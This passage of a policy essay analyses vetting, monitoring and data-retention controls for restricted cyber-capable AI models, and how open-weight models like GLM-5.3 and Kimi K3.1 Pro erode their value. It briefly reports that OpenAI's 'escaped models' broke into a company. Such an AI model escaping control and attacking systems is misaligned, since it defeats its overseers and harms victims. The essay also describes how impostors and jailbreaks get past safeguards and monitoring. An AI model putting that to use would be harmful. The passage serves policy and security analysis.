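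The worry extends to a partner's suppliers. An attacker who reads that a bank has a restricted model might target the company that manages the bank's laptops instead of the bank itself. Criminals look for weak suppliers, such as the AI vendor whose keys a Russian-speaking group stole. Anthropic's account of that theft does not indicate that the group worked from a list of programme members.

The Mythos incident doesn't support the worry either. Anthropic had named some of its partners that same day, but the group reportedly gained access through an evaluation contractor, which it knew about because one of its members worked there. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck argued to SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's publicity had acted as a challenge to people left out of the programme. That may be true of the publicity about the model's power, but the group didn't need the partners' names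 to get in.

Microsoft's record is harder to interpret. In the one proven leak, a member was responsible, so the leak didn't depend on the public member list. If intruders stole the information from a member in 2021 or 2025, the list might have helped them choose a target, but nobody has established that a member was the source. Simply comparing attacks on named and unnamed partners wouldn't show whether the list helps attackers, because the named partners tend to be famous companies that attract attackers anyway.

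The list's one clear use has been to let outsiders see that Chinese companies belonged to MAPP and question whether they should, long before Microsoft restricted them. By contrast, government officials worried about a China-linked Glasswing partner, but the public could not take part in that discussion.

Hiding the names of approved firms also protects them less once the criteria are public. An attacker can search public directories for testing firms with the accreditations Anthropic accepts and list those likely to have Red Team Access. Many firms on the list would never have applied, so the attacker would waste some effort. A small firm in such a directory should therefore protect its account as if attackers already knew it had access.

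## How much security depends on admission at all

Admission rules, public or secret, can't stop someone who steals an approved firm's login or an employee who turns dishonest after the firm joins. That is one reason to think the dispute over publishing the rules matters less than it seems.

Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argued that admission to a restricted-model programme does not show that a company is ready to connect a flaw-finding model to its own code and logs, so the company needs its own guardrails. Kale was advising honest customers, but the argument partly applies to stopping adversaries too. If an approved bank gives the model to too many employees, a criminal needs only one careless employee, and the criteria for admitting the bank are irrelevant. The argument doesn't apply to a front company, which has no reason to restrain itself, so someone has to keep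 it out or catch it later.

OpenAI states on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It uses them alongside its other safeguards, and applicants must agree to answer further questions after they get access.

### Controls after approval

Anthropic prohibits certain activities in every tier of its Cyber Verification Program: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Most of these bans make sense whoever is asking. A client may let a tester break into a network, but hardly any client wants the tester to wipe it. The ban on stated malicious intent is weaker because people can avoid it by not stating their intent.

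Much other misuse looks like honest work, so a reviewer also needs to know what else the account has been doing. Anthropic therefore requires data retention by default, keeping records of how customers use the model. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, people review the flags, and Anthropic can then narrow or withdraw access. The random reviews discussed earlier would fit into this process.

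Account security limits the damage when someone steals a login. Anthropic makes customers assign the program to particular workspaces in its developer console, and advises them to reserve the highest tier for the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access. Every administrator counts towards the upper tiers' limits on approved users. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it complies. These rules impose some of the discipline that Kale wants from customers.

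Closing an impostor's account quickly can take away much of what they gain. Suppose a restricted model is about 22 weeks ahead of anything the impostor could download. If the developer closes the account after three weeks, about as long as criminals used the stolen Anthropic key in the ShinyHunters case, the impostor has had about a seventh of that head start. They still know about any flaws the model found before the account was closed.

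These controls are hard to judge because neither Anthropic's help page nor OpenAI's application page gives the number of vetted accounts closed or cases of misuse confirmed. The closest substitute is Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August, but that finding predates the current tiers. It would be more useful if developers disclosed how many vetted accounts they suspended for misuse, how long each had been active, and how many suspensions were mistakes. Publishing these figures yearly would reveal very little about how a developer detects misuse.

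### Use without data retention

Some customers have good reasons not to want a developer to store their work. A red team's conversations may describe flaws that its company hasn't fixed, and anyone who broke into the developer's storage could exploit those flaws.

Without those records, a developer may still be able to block a request as it arrives, but it can't review the request later. If a hospital reports a break-in in March, investigators can't search February's conversations for the account responsible. An honest tester who triggers a false alarm also has no stored history to show that the work was legitimate.

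Anthropic lets an organisation that already has a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos use every model in the program with zero data retention, though only for internal work. It tells customers on Amazon Bedrock to ask their account team about an exemption, but its help page doesn't list the conditions for getting one. Applicants can therefore read the criteria for joining the program, but not those for joining with less monitoring. A developer has to trust an exempted organisation more than the others, so the standard for exemption should be stricter than the standard for admission.

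Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This could keep details of a bank's unpatched flaws off Anthropic's servers. The service's value for monitoring will depend on whether reviewers can read the data when they need to, which Anthropic does not explain on its help page.

### Open-weight substitutes

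All of these controls work only if the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the model) and run it privately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training easily.

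An adversary with a good open-weight model has less to gain from deceiving a vetter, so the value of any admission rule depends on how far ahead the restricted models are. In July, AISI estimated that lead at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks. The lead had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

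The next model in that series, GLM-5.3, arrived in August. Its developer, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics warned that such safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

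Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They also concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly lower estimate of GLM-5.3's ability. A gap of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put the model level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

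Even so, GLM-5.3 can attack software that millions of people use. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the underlying flaws and compromise six recent Firefox releases. An attack that could read files on a visitor's computer cost about $1,000 in computing.

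Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried to reduce the risk by removing hacking material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

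AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi then performed about as well as Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks. These networks had stronger defences than the earlier ones, including real-time antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on one of them, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. A difference of one attempt doesn't show that either model is better.

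*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. The $60,000 that Conti spent on its Cobalt Strike licence would pay for about 1,400 such attacks, although attacks on real companies may well cost more.

Moonshot AI caught up quickly. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as Kimi K3 with much more computing used in the later stages of training.

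| Open-weight model | Released in 2026 | Closed models at a similar level | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | None named; better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models | None given | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
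| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, with weights in November | Claude Mythos 5, from June | 4 to 5 months, counting from the release dates | AISI |

Closed models improved over the same months, and AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held". Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest network. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten the most difficult one AISI had built.

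### Who still needs to get in

Suppose a criminal group expects to make $100,000 with a restricted model and $85,000 with one it can download. Getting through vetting is then worth $15,000. In the earlier example with ten signals, passing cost an impostor $20,000 under a public rule and an average of $44,000 under a hidden one with free retries, so the group would not apply under either. If it expected to make only $40,000 with the downloaded model, getting through vetting would be worth $60,000, and the group would apply under both rules. Hiding the rule changes the group's decision only if the extra value of the restricted model is between $20,000 and $44,000.

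Criminals who attack small, poorly protected companies probably get little extra value from a restricted model now. An intelligence service trying to break into a well-defended ministry has more use for a model that can beat AISI's hardest network, and it could easily afford $44,000. If so, open-weight models mainly draw away from restricted models the adversaries that a secret rule was most likely to deter.

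Defenders outside the programmes face stronger attackers as open-weight models improve. In *The safety penalty* (2026), Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that restrictive models hamper teams responding to a live attack while attackers work without such limits. Defenders can download the open-weight models too. Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu made this argument for GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools. The company that OpenAI's escaped models broke into in July had already used a Chinese model in its investigation.

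But a small water utility may lack the hardware or staff to run such a model, and a defence contractor's customers may forbid Chinese software. Wrongly rejecting organisations like these does more harm as open-weight models improve.

### What a lead of months is worth

A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal, since Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. AISI describes this lead as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders benefit only if fixes reach users quickly, because an attacker with an open-weight model can turn a published fix into an exploit, as the Firefox experiments show.

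The lead also continues when a developer adds a newer model to its access program. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic had added Mythos 5.2 to its Cyber Verification Program. An impostor who passes vetting once could therefore keep getting newer models, and stay months ahead of what anyone can download, until the developer notices. A mistaken admission is thus worse than a single model's lead would suggest, which is a good reason to check members again before giving them a much stronger model.

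Developers can't rely on monitoring to catch every mistake in admission. They see only what happens on their own systems, so they may miss harmful work that someone does slowly or finishes elsewhere. The forum group that got access to Mythos through a contractor reportedly used it for two weeks before Bloomberg's story, though only for harmless tasks.

Monitoring is also harder in the tiers with the most dangerous models. On a public model, a request for a working exploit is a warning sign in itself, but an approved red team may make such requests every day. Admission determines who works under those looser limits. If one approved user in 1,000 is hostile, reviewers will spend nearly all their time on innocent people whose work looks suspicious. If one in 20 is hostile, reviewers are much more likely to find an impostor, but they also have many more to find.

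Withdrawing access also depends on knowing who the user is. A front company that loses its account can apply again under another name, so the ban only forces it to submit a new application. Checking the owners and staff behind each applicant makes it harder to return this way, even if everyone knows that the developer checks.
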